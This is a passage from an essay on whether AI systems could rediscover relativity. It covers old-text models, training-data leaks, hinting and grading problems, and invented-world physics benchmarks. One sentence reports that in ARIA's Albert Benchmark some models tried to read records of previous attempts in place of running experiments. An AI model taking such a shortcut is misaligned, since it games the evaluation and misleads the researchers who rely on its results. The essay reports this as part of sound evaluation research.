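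Another group's results support those doubts. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports several models' scores on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science. Before its further training, GPT-1900 got 23.9%, about the score expected from guessing among four answers. A model this weak is unlikely to have derived relativity from observations. If some of its later answers sounded like Einstein, much of the physics probably came from the prompts, the further training or a generous judge.

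The test is in modern English, which puts old-text models at a disadvantage. When Luo and colleagues rewrote part of a different test in older prose, GPT-1900's score rose from 32.3% to 36.0%, while the modern models did worse. So unfamiliar language explains some of GPT-1900's weakness, but probably not most of it.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe Talkie, a larger model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They quote Hassabis's question about general relativity, but Talkie can't be used to answer it because relativity was already famous by 1930. They suggest testing such models on later inventions instead, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935.

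They also tested whether models that had never read about digital computers could write programs in Python after seeing a few examples. They gave Talkie a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it correctly wrote the function to decode it. Talkie only had to change a plus sign to a minus sign, and all the correct programs were about this simple. Still, it could not have remembered the answer from a programming textbook.

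Luo and colleagues built a third model, TypewriterLM, with a cutoff of 1913. They mention the Einstein test as a use for such models but do not report trying it. Their results for these models and for Qwen3-4B, a small modern one, were:

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Historical text (tokens) | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | about 22 billion | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 27.9% |
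| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | none separately | 51.6% |

### Too little to read

Qwen3-4B is about the same size as GPT-1900 and much smaller than Talkie, so size alone does not explain the scores. Levine and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training a model on modern web pages with the same design and amount of computation as Talkie. The modern model did better on average, though the two were similar at understanding language and handling numbers. On tests of knowledge, removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

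They suspect that much of the remaining gap comes from poor transcription and differences in subject matter. The software that turns scans of old books into text makes many mistakes. With the same amount of computation, models trained on its output reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Such mistakes are likely to be especially harmful in physics, because a missing exponent changes an equation and is harder to recover than a garbled word, which a reader can often guess from the rest of the sentence.

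The available text may also contain little of the relevant physics. Royal Society papers make up 0.13% of TypewriterLM's text, although some of the books are also about science. Both TypewriterLM and Talkie were trained mainly on English text, while Einstein and Minkowski published mainly in German. A model with a nominal cutoff of 1911 therefore may not have been trained on what a physicist in Berlin had read by then.

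A sceptic could point out that Einstein needed far less text. Someone who read 300 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about a billion words in twenty years, far fewer than GPT-1900 was trained on. If a model fails because 22 billion tokens are not enough, it learns from text much less efficiently than a person does, but that doesn't tell us how well it can reason once it has learned enough.

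Today's best models are far better at physics than Talkie. The Russian news report *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading expert nearly a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The problems required known methods rather than a new theory, but Talkie could not solve any of them. Astra can't take the historical-cutoff test, however, because it already knows relativity. So does every other current model that might be good enough to pass, and the models that don't know it are too weak.

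More old text would be of limited help. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That version of ChatGPT often got physics problems wrong even though its training data included modern physics. Wolf's version avoids the shortage of old text by using a recent discovery, but discoveries as important as relativity are seldom made just after a model's training ends. Researchers can also disguise a historical episode or invent a world with its own laws.

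### Keeping the future out

Contamination happens when the answer, or a hint of it, gets into a system's training data or prompts. Levine and colleagues describe models like theirs as "contamination-free by construction", but they report that Talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some information about the United Nations. Later knowledge can get in through misdated books, or through modern introductions and footnotes added to old ones.

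Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to a different cause, misdated periodicals. Library records often date a periodical by the year its first volume appeared, so their filter let through later volumes of periodicals founded before 1913. TypewriterLM therefore learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The same mistake could ruin a test on relativity, because *Annalen der Physik*, which published Einstein's 1905 paper and his 1916 account of general relativity, goes back to the 1790s, so the volumes containing them could pass the filter.

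On a test of historical events, none of the old-text models scored above 0.9% on events after its cutoff, even with lenient marking. But GPT-1900 scored only 13.5% on events before its cutoff, so its low score on later events is partly due to poor recall of historical events in general. Talkie scored highest on the earlier events, at 53.3%, and also had the most leaks. Luo and colleagues expect leaks to become a bigger problem as the models grow.

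Another check measures how improbable a model rates descriptions of events from different years. This is measured in bits of surprise. If the model gives the next word a probability of 1/8, that word counts as 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. Surprise should rise for events after the cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested a model of classical Chinese with an 1840 cutoff and found that surprise rose gradually, starting before 1840. One reason was that the court chronicles for the years after 1820 were not compiled until 1856.

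New physics also takes time to get into books, so a library that stops in 1911 may contain little about work from the previous few years. A high average surprise over thousands of events cannot show that one particular idea is missing.

Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 would be much easier than training one on old texts, but Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn in *Time Machine Experiments* that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge. They add that the cutoff has to apply to the whole system people use, including any training after the model has learned from old texts. Talkie's makers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers during this later training. After such training, an earlier version of Talkie began to write in lists like those on modern websites. Modern ideas about physics might get in the same way.

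TypewriterLM tried to avoid this by building its practice answers from words in old passages and a short list of common words such as "the", but still used Claude to write some of the questions.

### Hints from the examiners

The prompt can reveal more of the answer than the training data does. Suppose a physics textbook from 1900 relies on twenty assumptions and a new theory requires giving up two of them, so there are 190 possible pairs. If the prompt lists four assumptions to question, including the right two, only six pairs are left, and the examiner has done most of the searching that Einstein had to do without a list.

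Benrimoh and his colleagues warn against this kind of help, but one of their examples includes it. They suggest asking a system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed this in 1904, and it is one of the conclusions the system is supposed to reach. Testers could reduce the risk by copying questions word for word from papers of the period.

The research assistants are another source of hints. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst investigated Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to answer sums by tapping its hoof. Pfungst found that Hans was responding to his questioners' tiny, unconscious movements, and that the horse failed when the questioner did not know the answer. It would be hard to find a competent physicist who does not know about relativity, and an assistant could give the system a similar clue by supplying one measurement promptly but asking why another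 is needed.

Even a neutral question shows the system what is worth investigating. Shalyt and colleagues think that choosing the question is the hardest part, and Wolf makes a similar point about the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. Wolf considers the move an excellent answer to a question that the rules of Go had already set, and he thinks inventing Go would have been closer to what Einstein did. A system could pass the Einstein Test under the proposed protocol without showing that it can choose the question itself.

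### Marking the answer

Testers also have to decide what counts as deriving relativity. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light, sent the two halves back and forth along arms at right angles, and brought them together again. If the Earth moves through the ether at speed v and each arm has length L, the round trips should take different times:

Along the motion: (2L/c)/(1 − v²/c²)

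Across the motion: (2L/c)/√(1 − v²/c²)

Michelson and Morley did not find the difference they expected. As Djajadikerta recounts, Lorentz kept the idea of the ether and proposed that objects moving through it become shorter. If the first arm shrinks by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), the two times are equal. A model could reach the right equations this way and still keep the older idea of time, as Lorentz did. Testers could check for this by asking the model whether two events that happen at the same time for one observer must happen at the same time for every other observer.

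General relativity is easier to assess because it makes new predictions. The bending of starlight is a better test than Mercury's orbit, which a model could match without relativity. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall noticed that he could account for the orbit by changing the 2 in Newton's inverse-square law to 2.00000016. General relativity predicts that starlight bends by about 1.75 seconds of arc at the edge of the Sun, roughly twice Einstein's 1911 figure, because the curvature of space adds to the effect he had already calculated. Nobody measured the bending until 1919, so a model trained only on earlier texts could not have fitted its theory to the result.

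A model used as a judge has been trained on the modern theory, so it may read relativity into a vague remark such as "time depends on the observer". Judges can also reject good answers. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, researchers at Yale and elsewhere rechecked 250 model answers that had been marked wrong on physics tests and found only 12 real physics mistakes. In the test that Astra nearly completed, the examiners at first marked several of its correct answers wrong because their own solutions contained errors.

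A new theory would be even harder to grade if it came in an unfamiliar form. Physicists can write general relativity in terms of torsion, a kind of twisting, instead of curvature, and get the same predictions. A committee that looked only for Einstein's symbols might not recognize that version.

Benrimoh and his colleagues also propose giving a successful system all current knowledge and asking for a new breakthrough. The answer couldn't have leaked into the training data because nobody would know it yet, but that would also leave no known answer to check the result against. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published a new approach to quantum gravity in November 2026 after working extensively with GPT-6 Astra. Another physicist, Jonathan Oppenheim, pointed to problems the AI had introduced, and the mathematician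 Peter Woit called the work a "publicity stunt".

### How much a pass would prove

We can use Bayes' theorem to work out how much a result should change our minds. We start with the odds that a model is competent at building physical theories. We then multiply those odds by the chance that a competent model would get the result, divided by the chance that an incompetent one would.

Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a model is competent, which is odds of 1 to 4. In a clean test with a neutral prompt, suppose a competent model would pass 30% of the time and an incompetent one 3% of the time, through luck or an undetected leak. A pass multiplies the odds by 10, to 10 to 4, which is a probability of 71%. Now suppose that hints raise the chances of passing to 50% and 25%. A pass then only doubles the odds. All these figures are invented for illustration:

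| Test | Competent model passes | Incompetent model passes | Probability of competence after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30% | 3% | 71% | 15% |
| With hints | 50% | 25% | 33% | 14% |

The value of a pass depends mostly on how easily an incompetent model could have passed. The number of attempts matters for the same reason. If an incompetent model produces an acceptable theory once in 200 attempts, it has a 92% chance of producing at least one acceptable theory in 500 attempts. Levine and colleagues gave their models 100 attempts at each Python problem, which is reasonable when a computer can check the programs. But if a physicist reads 500 theories and picks out the one that matches Einstein's, the physicist has done part of the work, so the model should have to choose its own best answer.

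If a model derived relativity in a test free of leaked later knowledge, and the result was repeated with other discoveries, that would be strong evidence of competence. It would also refute the claim that only a human-like mind can come up with such a theory, unless the model itself turned out to be human-like in the relevant way.

The model might have used Hilbert's variational method or started from a spin-2 particle, as physicists have since done, so deriving relativity would not show that it had thought as Einstein did. Its mistakes would reveal more about its reasoning than its final equations would. If it rejected the right equations for the same mistaken reason as Einstein and Grossmann in 1913, that would be some evidence that it was following similar steps, though researchers would need to check that it had not read about their mistake. Success would also not be evidence that the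 model was conscious, because the test does not depend on whether it has experiences.

### How much a failure would prove

Nearly everyone would fail this test. Thousands of physicists in 1911 knew the relevant facts and reasoned well without deriving general relativity, so passing can't be necessary for reasoning. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* describes a system that fails as merely a clever tool for search and statistics, but by that standard the same description would fit almost every physicist of the time.

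Suppose we think a model is as likely to be able to reason as not, and that one in a million models that can reason would pass the test. Failing the test would then lower the probability that the model can reason by much less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

Elon Musk objected to Hassabis's proposal for a related reason. NewsNowGR reports his view that Einstein was an extreme exception, so the test defines superintelligence rather than human-level general intelligence. Hassabis can reply that he asks for everything human brains can do, and Einstein's brain derived relativity. In an interview reported in heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he stressed that he means "all" human cognitive abilities. But no single person has every ability that some human has shown, so by this definition no individual has general intelligence. Chen and colleagues avoid that result by comparing machines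 with individual people. The disagreement is about what to call general intelligence, and it doesn't affect whether a system that fails the test can reason.

A small model's failure is also weak evidence against its architecture. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a transformer could produce relativity if it were large enough and had enough training text. Even if that were true, a model the size of GPT-1900 might have only a one in a thousand chance of doing so. Its failure would then lower the 20% to 19.98%. A poor result may also come from the training text, since Talkie and its modern twin have the same architecture but get different scores.

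Repeated failures by much better models would be stronger evidence. In the clean test in the table, one failure lowers the probability of competence from 20% to 15%, but five independent failures on different discoveries would lower it to about 5%. These failures would still be evidence about only one demanding kind of reasoning, and a model that couldn't invent relativity might still be competent at deduction, diagnosis or finding mistakes in other people's theories.

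### Ideas already in the air

Some people would not be impressed by a pass even in a clean test, because the system might only have combined existing ideas. Special relativity is the best example. By 1904 Lorentz had published its equations, and Henri Poincaré had discussed how moving observers could set their clocks by exchanging light signals and had named a principle of relativity. A system trained on their work would need to add very little to derive the theory.

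But Einstein had most of these ideas to work with too. So did Lorentz and Poincaré, and neither gave up the ether. A large part of the discovery was seeing which ideas belonged together and which one to discard. If a model did the same, it would be odd to credit Einstein with insight but call the model's work mere recombination.

The objection does raise a good question about what else the machine could do, since a system that can take the last step towards a theory may be unable to take the first. Researchers could investigate this by training the same model with several cutoff dates, or by removing particular authors from the training data. If a model found special relativity only when the data included Lorentz's papers, it would have shown that it could reinterpret his equations. If it succeeded without Lorentz or Poincaré, it would have had to do much of their work in addition to Einstein's.

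General relativity is a better choice in this respect because fewer people were close to it. Max Abraham and Gunnar Nordström also proposed new theories of gravity soon after 1911, but neither began by treating gravity as the curvature of space and time. A model that followed the most common ideas of the period might well have come up with a theory like Nordström's, in which the Sun does not bend starlight.

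## What do tests in invented worlds add?

A researcher can make up laws of nature for an invented world, which we can call a hidden-law world. The researcher describes what happens there, or lets a model experiment, and asks the model to work out the laws. No book contains these laws, so no model can have memorised them. Researchers can therefore test today's best models instead of training a weaker one on old texts.

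Computers were finding laws in data long before language models existed. Pat Langley's program BACON, described in 1981, rediscovered Kepler's rule that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. In 2020, Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark's AI Feynman recovered 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Both programs searched for formulas that fitted the numbers. Unlike language models, they were not trained on physics books, so they could not have reproduced the answers from them.

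### Hiding the names

Disguising a real discovery is easier than inventing a world. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues propose turning landmark discoveries into puzzles without the technical vocabulary. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small test of this kind on a language model with 20 billion parameters. For each of five episodes, the model had to pick which of two explanations, such as relativity and Lorentz's ether, reinterpreted existing ideas. It was right in 87% of 60 trials when it could see the names, but in 48% when they were hidden, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

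The model still chose relativity every time, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) identifies the theory whatever the symbols are called. On the other four episodes, it was right only about 35% of the time without the names.

The paper concludes that the model was recalling these episodes more than judging them. But memory can't be the only reason the names helped, because they also raised the model's score from 25% to 83% on two episodes made up for the test. A name shows what sort of thing a symbol stands for, which can help even when the reader has never seen the explanation before.

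In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Panchekha disguised the problem that led Kepler to elliptical orbits. He simulated 30 years of observations of a sun and a Mars-like planet from an Earth-like planet, and gave ChatGPT Pro about 15,000 of them without labels. He told it that the data came from a "nanocircuit" experiment and followed a simple, almost geometrical pattern. The model worked out that some of the numbers were angles and tried combinations of circles. One combination was equivalent to both planets circling the sun, but the model had not reached ellipses after 67 minutes.

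Kepler also began with circles. He gave them up because his best circular model was off by 8 minutes of arc (about 0.13 degrees), and he tried an egg shape before he settled on the ellipse. The search took several years. Kepler also knew that he was watching the sky from a moving planet, a fact Panchekha hid from the model. Panchekha thinks he may have made the problem too hard, and a single run is weak evidence. If the model had succeeded, a sceptic could have replied that it had recognised the solar system, an objection that a test with an invented law avoids.

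### A world where force sets speed

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in three worlds, with five attempts per model in each. In the easiest world, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv) instead of mass times acceleration (F = ma). The models read 12 observations in everyday language and never saw the formula. For example, a block moves at full speed as soon as a steady pull begins, stops as soon as the pull ends, and moves twice as fast if the pull is twice as strong.

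Each attempt had four stages:

1. Induction: find a small set of rules that explains the observations.
2. Formulation: restate the rules precisely enough for someone else to apply them.
3. Prediction: use the rules to predict what happens in new situations.
4. Review: look back over the earlier answers for mistakes.

Each stage ran in a new session, where the model was given only the text of its earlier answers. This helped Zhang see where an attempt went wrong.

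Suppose a force of 6 units pulls a block with a mass of 2 units. In an invented world where F = mv, the block immediately moves at 3 metres per second, so it covers 30 metres in 10 seconds and 60 metres in 20 seconds. In our world, where F = ma, it starts from rest and accelerates at 3 metres per second squared. It therefore covers ½at², which is 150 metres in 10 seconds and 600 metres in 20 seconds. Doubling the time doubles the distance in the invented world but quadruples it in ours. A model that had found the right rule but answered "four times as far" would be right that the block goes further, but would have wrongly used ordinary physics to work out how much.

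None of the 45 numerical predictions in this world contained such a slip. Zhang reports that Gemini went wrong earlier, when it brought F = ma into its rules in four of its five attempts. However, in three of those four attempts it made every prediction correctly for F = mv, which is hard to explain if its rules really were Newton's.

Only 6 of the 15 attempts passed overall. Nine would have passed if only the physics had counted, but in this world a model also had to organise its rules well, without repeating itself or leaving them unconnected. GPT-5.5 got the rules, the restatement and the predictions right every time but failed three attempts for poor organisation.

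The F = mv world also resembles the real motion of tiny things in a thick fluid. A bacterium, for example, stops moving almost as soon as it stops swimming. Zhang's observations rule out a resisting fluid, since the block behaves the same way in open space, but a model could still use the pattern it learned from such fluids. An invented law prevents a model from copying the answer, but not from using what it knows about similar cases. People do this too, and it is often a good way to reason.

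### Two harder worlds

Zhang's second world follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster, a cart moves only while something pushes it, and smoke rises without being pushed. The models' training data certainly covered this theory, but mostly as a mistaken one, so the models had to treat it as true despite their training. Again, 6 of 15 attempts passed: four by GPT-5.5, two by Claude and none by Gemini.

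Some of the failures clearly came from using modern physics, but others seem harshly graded. One question asked what a feather would do in a chamber with no air. The expected answer was that such a chamber is impossible, as Aristotle thought, but none of the 12 observations implies this. One of them is that a pebble falls faster through air than through honey, so someone might sensibly infer that a feather would fall quickly if there were no air. In one attempt Claude predicted that the feather would fall straight down, and Zhang counted this as a failure.

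In the third, Decay World, every directly measured quantity, such as the size of a pendulum's swing, a temperature or a rate of spin, falls by 1% a second. None of the 15 attempts passed. All 60 numerical predictions had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong amount. The model's most common mistake was to treat energy as the thing that decays and work out the other quantities from it.

For example, if a pendulum starts with a swing of 10 degrees and the angle shrinks by 1% a second, the swing should be 10 × 0.99³⁰, or about 7.4 degrees, after 30 seconds. If the energy fell by 1% a second instead, the angle would shrink by only about 0.5% a second, because the energy of a small swing is proportional to the square of its angle. The swing would then be about 8.6 degrees after 30 seconds. Zhang concludes that the models' ability to predict what will happen was separate from their ability to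 calculate how much.

That is a fair conclusion about the pendulum, but another question, about how far a marble's orbit will shrink in a minute from a radius of one metre, is flawed. The expected answer is 0.55 metres. Decay World is supposed to keep ordinary gravity, under which a marble moves faster in a smaller orbit, so its speed and radius cannot both fall. If we apply the 1% slowing to the marble's motion and keep ordinary gravity, the radius shrinks by about 2% a second, to about 0.30 metres after a minute. Since the world's rules are ambiguous, a model that gave this answer would have reasoned well.

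The marking is another reason for caution. Two language models, from the Claude and GPT families, judged the answers, and a human audit settled their disagreements. In an early round on Aristotle's world, the audit agreed with the GPT judge in 14 of 17 disputes, but in the F = mv world it agreed with the Claude judge in 10 of 12. With only five attempts per model in each world, many of the differences between the tested models could also be due to chance.

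The models were poor at finding their own mistakes. In 22 of the 30 attempts that contained a physics mistake, the model reviewed its work and reported no mistakes. But if some of the answers counted as mistakes were sensible, like the one about the feather, the models were right not to report them.

### Finding laws by experiment

ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes the Albert Benchmark, in which models have to choose their own experiments, whereas Zhang's models were given their observations. ARIA, a British agency that funds research, built five virtual worlds based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect, each with about five invented rules. In a program called Albert, a language model proposes hypotheses, picks one to test, runs the experiment on simulated instruments and repeats the process for up to 24 hours.

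GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini found every rule in the cause-and-effect world, and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in the ecology, genetics or physics worlds. The scoring was generous, because ARIA counted only the best of three runs and did not penalise wrong rules. A model could therefore submit a long list of guesses without lowering its score. Still, it seems unlikely that a model could find all five chemistry rules by luck or from memory.

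ARIA also found that an invented world doesn't by itself prevent contamination. In early runs, some models tried to read records of previous attempts instead of experimenting, so ARIA had to isolate the runs from one another. It also keeps the rules secret so they don't end up in future models' training data.

In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test. They built 22 worlds of moving particles with unusual forces, such as one that regularly switches between attraction and repulsion, and told the models that the laws might differ from ours. Each model placed test particles and saw where they went. It then had to explain the law in words and write a program that predicted new paths. To pass, it needed both an accurate program and an explanation that another model judged to be good.

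Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% when it needed only one success in five attempts. GPT-5.5 made more accurate predictions but passed fewer worlds. Its predictions kept improving as it did more experiments, but its explanations stopped improving after about four rounds. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that it settled on a law early and then only adjusted the numbers in it. Both models did badly when the law depended on something they could not observe directly, such as hidden particles or an extra dimension.

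### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues give a clearer example of accurate prediction without the expected law. They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict each planet's next position very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and looked for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force falls with the square of the distance, but the formulas they found made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

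Vafa and colleagues suspect that the network had learned rules of thumb for particular cases. Their result is good evidence that it did not predict orbits by calculating Newtonian forces. It is weaker evidence that the network had no general method, because orbits can be predicted without calculating forces. Kepler predicted the planets' positions better than anyone before him, using laws that don't include the force of gravity. A researcher would have to look inside the network to find out what method it used.

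The network also differs from the models in the other tests because nobody asked it to find a law during training. It only had to predict the next position, a task that creates little pressure to find one. Wiemann and colleagues were right to ask for an explanation as well as a prediction, since a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

### Without being told to look

In all these tests, researchers tell the model that there is something to discover. Yang, Wang and colleagues removed that hint in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026). They put 12 models in a simulated room with balls and boxes and told them only to explore freely and report what they learned. In 14 versions of the room, one law of physics was different. The models could push, throw and hold objects, and build simple tools such as a pendulum or a weighing platform.

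GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law in 7 of its 42 runs (16.7%), and the other 11 models never did. In one room, a force constantly drives a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object briefly switches the force off. Astra noticed the red ball start moving while it was holding a blue one, so it postponed its planned collision, measured the delay and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its plan.

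The marking was strict, so a model that scored zero may still have noticed something. A report had to give the complete law, including when it applies, and support it with experiments. In one run, Astra failed because it showed that red balls attract each other but not how the attraction changes with distance. Claude Opus 5 named the right law as often as Astra passed, but the judge, again a language model, never accepted its evidence. In a room with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36% of reports, either because they claimed an altered law that was not there or because they explained ordinary physics without enough evidence.

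Shalyt and colleagues think that choosing the right question is the hardest part of discovery, and this experiment gives their view some support. Astra succeeded in 12 of 42 runs when Yang and colleagues told it that the laws might be unusual and gave it a clue, compared with 7 without this help, although chance could explain a difference this small. But Astra still failed in 30 runs after the help had nearly given it the question, so finding and testing a complete answer was also hard. It tended to stop after about 40 of the 100 turns it was allowed, and raising the limit to 500 made no difference.

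### Would people bring their habits too?

Neither Zhang nor Yang and colleagues tested people in their worlds, so we can't say how a person would have scored. But there is good evidence that people have their own assumptions about physics. In the early 1980s, the psychologist Michael McCloskey and his colleagues asked students where a ball would land if someone dropped it while walking. About half said it would fall straight down. The ball actually keeps moving forward as it falls, though it would fall straight down in Zhang's F = mv world.

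Beginners might therefore do better than physicists on some questions in that world. It would be odd to conclude that they reason better, since their habits would just happen to suit that world. Training does not fully remove such habits. Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel found in 2012 that adults were slower and less accurate at judging scientific statements that contradict childhood intuitions, even when they had learned the science many years earlier.

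A model that slips back into ordinary physics may therefore be able to work out new laws but suffer interference from the physics it has already learned. To test this explanation, researchers could include the rule of Decay World in the prompt and ask the same questions. If the model still treated energy as the thing that decays, its difficulty would be in applying an unfamiliar rule rather than finding one. Researchers could then ask physics students the same questions to see whether the students make the same mistakes.

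### A new law or a new concept?

Someone who discovers that F = mv in an invented world has found a new law but needs no new ideas, since force, mass and speed are all familiar. All invented worlds have this limit, because their designers can write only laws they can already express. Wiemann and colleagues describe their own worlds as "deliberately curated rather than genuinely novel".

Their worlds with hidden particles come closer to invention, since the solver has to propose something that nobody can see. Urbain Le Verrier did this for the real solar system in 1846, when he predicted an unknown planet, Neptune, from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. But planets were already a familiar idea, and language models are trained on a lot of text about unseen matter. Einstein's change to the idea of time was different because it changed what it means for two events to happen at once, rather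 than adding an object to the world.

A designer could get closer to this by building a world whose laws become simple only after the solver defines a quantity that no instrument measures. The solver would be inventing a concept new to that world, even if the designer had thought of it first. Understanding melting required a similar step. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Black noticed that melting ice takes in heat without getting warmer. People had often treated heat and temperature as the same thing, and nobody could make sense of melting until they separated the two.

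Some concepts come from problems in a theory rather than from experiments of this kind. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* looks at eight episodes in which particle physicists formed a new concept, and finds that its methods, which build concepts from measurements, account for only two. Four of the others began with a problem in the theory. For example, one particle seemed to consist of three identical quarks in the same state, which quantum theory forbids. Physicists resolved this by proposing that quarks have a further property, now called colour, in which the three could differ.

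General relativity also began with a conflict between theories. The worlds in these tests have no earlier theories for a new observation to contradict. A designer could give the model two invented theories that each fit their own experiments but cannot both be true, then ask it for a third that explains everything the first two got right.
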